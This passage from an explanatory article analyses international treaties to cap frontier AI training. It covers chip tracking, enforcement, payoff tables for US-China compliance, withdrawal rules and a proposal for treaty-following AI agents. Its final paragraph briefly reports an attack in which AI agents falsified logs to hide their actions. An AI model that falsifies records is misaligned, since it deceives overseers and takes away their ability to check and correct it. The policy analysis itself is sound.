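| How others check | Audits of models, security and management | Tracking chips and monitoring their use | Relies on methods proposed elsewhere |
| Response to a violation | Institutes can pause development | Penalties that could extend to force | Mainly damage to the violator's reputation |
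| How the limit ends or changes | Terms adapt to new research | Experts agree that superintelligence can be made safe | After a fixed period, a new body sets conditions for raising the cap |

Chips are easier to track than software because training a large model requires so many of them. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's limit in about 29 days, while 16 would need about five years. MIRI wants states to declare and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

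Audits of the models themselves are harder to rely on. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI safety institute, which has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. American and Chinese institutes could therefore draw different conclusions from the same results. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose requiring developers to prove that a model is safe, so that an unclear result would count against release. This would put pressure on the institutes to accept weak evidence, because a strict standard could stop all development.

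### Violators, outsiders and exit

Under MIRI's draft, the coalition could act against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including countries that had never joined. Measures could include sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. This follows from MIRI's view that one successful project anywhere could kill everyone. But a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, so the threat might not be credible.

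Finke assumes, less hopefully, that members cannot stop one another's training. A violator would mainly lose its reputation, and he doubts that this would matter much if countries with advanced AI no longer needed to trade with others. He also mentions a stronger arrangement, proposed by other researchers, in which members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could shut it down by withholding them. A government would need a great deal of trust in its rivals to give them such a key.

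Trade restrictions are a milder way to put pressure on outsiders. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries' AI regulation. Members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries, so a country would lose export markets by staying out. The policy would be expensive to apply to a large economy, and customs officials would struggle to tell which products AI had helped to make.

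Finke examined several earlier agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. An AI treaty needs such conditions more than a ban on biological weapons does, because its members would hope to eventually build what they had agreed to limit.

A fixed end date for the cap would be easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to start training the day it expired. A council of experts could decide when the risk had fallen enough, but governments might disagree with it about how to weigh unemployment against extinction. Companies would also work to satisfy whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not this made their models safer. Finke therefore recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out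 the conditions for raising the cap.

A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke imagines an outsider obtaining enough chips to match the members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished.

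Such a short notice period would do little to lock in the limit. A US president who gave notice on taking office in January would be free of it in May. By contrast, MIRI's draft would require a departing state to accept measures that left it unable to train dangerous systems.

### When two states would keep a limit

Suppose the United States and China agree to a limit, and each then decides whether to keep it. If only one country secretly exceeds it, that country gains 40 from being ahead and the other loses 60 from falling behind. If both exceed it, neither gets ahead. Each country that exceeds the limit also adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 500, an expected loss of 10 for each. All the numbers are invented. In each cell, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is for China.

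| | China keeps the limit | China exceeds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States keeps the limit | 0, 0 | −70, +30 |
| United States exceeds it | +30, −70 | −20, −20 |

Both countries would prefer 0 to −20. But each does better by exceeding the limit, whatever the other does, so without monitoring both end up with −20. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described at the A Coruña summit.

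A government that cheats on a treaty limiting frontier AI exposes itself to the catastrophe too, unlike one that runs a secret weapons programme in the arms control example. If governments believe the danger is great enough, their best choice changes from cheating to complying.

| Risk added by each country that exceeds the limit | Best choice if the other keeps the limit | Best choice if the other exceeds it |
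| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percentage points | Exceed (+30 against 0) | Exceed (−20 against −70) |
| 10 points | Keep (0 against −10) | Exceed (−100 against −110) |
| 15 points | Keep (0 against −35) | Keep (−135 against −150) |

At 15 points, neither country needs a treaty, because exceeding the limit is a mistake even if its rival does so. At 10 points, each wants to keep to the limit only if the other does. Monitoring can then work even without a penalty, by reassuring each country that the other is complying.

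At two points, monitoring also has to deter cheating. Suppose the other country may discover the secret project in time to stop it, before it brings any gain or danger, and then imposes a penalty. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − *d*) × (*G* − *r* × *C*) < *d* × *P*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain from being ahead, *r* the added risk of catastrophe, *C* its cost and *P* the penalty.

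| Case | Gain from being ahead | Added risk | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 40 | 2 points | 20 | Over 60% |
| Larger gain | 100 | 2 points | 20 | Over 82% |
| Greater danger | 40 | 6 points | 20 | Over 33% |
| Weaker penalty | 40 | 2 points | 5 | Over 86% |

Finke's treaty, which relies mainly on reputation, is probably closest to the last row. The size of the gain also depends on what officials believe. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who thinks this will value staying ahead highly and will want very reliable monitoring before accepting a limit.

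The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If China believed the added risk was 10 points and the United States believed it was two, China would keep the limit only if it expected the United States to keep it too, and the United States would cheat unless monitoring deterred it. Shared research on the risks could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections.

### Elections, companies and one-sided lock-in

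The tables treat each country as a single decision-maker that stays in power. An American administration lasts at most eight years, and its successor may value the limit differently. In the 10-point case, a country should keep the limit only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to abandon it. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current US president, they could have good reason to exceed the limit first if they expected the next president to abandon it.

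China's leaders do not face elections they could lose, so they have less to gain from a treaty that would bind a hostile successor. An American president who favoured limits would gain much more from binding successors but would find it harder to do, since the Senate could refuse its consent and a later president could withdraw. But American journalists, courts and members of Congress could help expose a secret violation by their own government, and China has fewer independent institutions that could do so. Washington might therefore worry more that China would cheat secretly, and Beijing might worry more that the United States would openly withdraw.

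Companies also affect what governments regard as a gain. The profits from exceeding a limit would go mostly to a few developers and chip-makers, while everyone would share the danger. If lobbying led a government to give double weight to the gain of 40 in the starting example, the chance of detection would have to rise from 60% to about 78%. Lobbying can also favour restrictions. A company that is ahead may welcome a cap that stops competitors from catching up, and Finke warns that some groups could try to keep an agreement in place after development had become safe.

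American voters might push the other way. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed the unlimited construction of data centres, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Critics of the data centres object mainly to noise and environmental damage, so it is unclear how many of these voters would support an agreement with China. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has gone further and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

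### Doubts about the risk, the checks and the United States

People who think the danger is small have little reason to want a limit. If there were no risk of catastrophe, both countries would get 0 in the first table whether they both kept the limit or both exceeded it, so the treaty would achieve nothing. It would also delay useful medicines and products, a harm the table leaves out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, over decades. They prefer to make society more resilient to misuse and accidents, and they warn that restricting who can build AI would concentrate power. If they are right, a strict cap would do more harm than good. Supporters of a treaty answer that the mistake of underestimating the danger could be impossible to correct.

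The conditional treaty is meant to accommodate this disagreement by stopping development only if the institutes find an unacceptable risk. But the institutes have no agreed test for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable, so they would face the same disagreement.

Other critics doubt that a cap on computation would hold, because training methods keep improving. If training efficiency doubled every year, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after three years what had originally required 8 × 10²⁴. Miotti and Wasil propose that members review the threshold at least once a year. Each review would give a reluctant government another chance to resist, and a lower cap would also be harder to police. A thousand H100s use between one and two megawatts of electricity and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors would be much more likely to find a large data centre than several hidden groups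 of chips that governments had bought before the treaty.

It is also doubtful that any US administration would join such a treaty or stay in it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said relations between the United States and China might not support much more than the limited results of the September summit. He pointed out that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has an obvious reason to accept the current order. The United States has also withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice and from the INF Treaty. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its proposal does not yet exist.

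Trump's position has shifted, though. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails", because the technology might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. This is weak evidence that he would accept a cap, but it suggests that his opposition to any limit isn't fixed, and a serious accident could change American policy faster than years of negotiation.

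### AI agents that obey treaties

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose a different way to make a commitment last. States would agree to use AI agents that follow their users' instructions but refuse to break a particular treaty. If an official asked such an agent to arrange a training run above the legal limit, it would check the request against the treaty and decline.

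An agent of this kind could make breaking a treaty less convenient, especially if a government depended on agents for its daily work. A new president can replace a few senior officials quickly, but might need months to replace the software throughout a department. This lock-in would not rely on courts or on threats from other countries.

But the government would still control the computers. It could retrain the agents, use others without the restriction, or give the task to people. Rival governments would have to check which agents it was using, and looking inside them could expose military secrets, as arms inspections can. An agent might also fail to recognise a violation if officials divided a forbidden project into harmless-looking parts.

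The agents would also need an interpretation of the treaty. A numerical cap is fairly easy to apply, but lawyers could disagree for years about whether a weapon is under "human control". A government that trained its own agents could train them to accept its own interpretation. The states would probably have to appoint a body to settle such questions and to tell the agents when a member had lawfully withdrawn.

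The Hugging Face attack points to a more basic difficulty, which is that agents that falsify logs to hide their actions cannot yet be trusted to enforce a treaty. Current tests cannot certify that a new agent would behave better. For now, the method suits small tasks that people supervise, such as warning an export official that a proposed sale might break an agreement.
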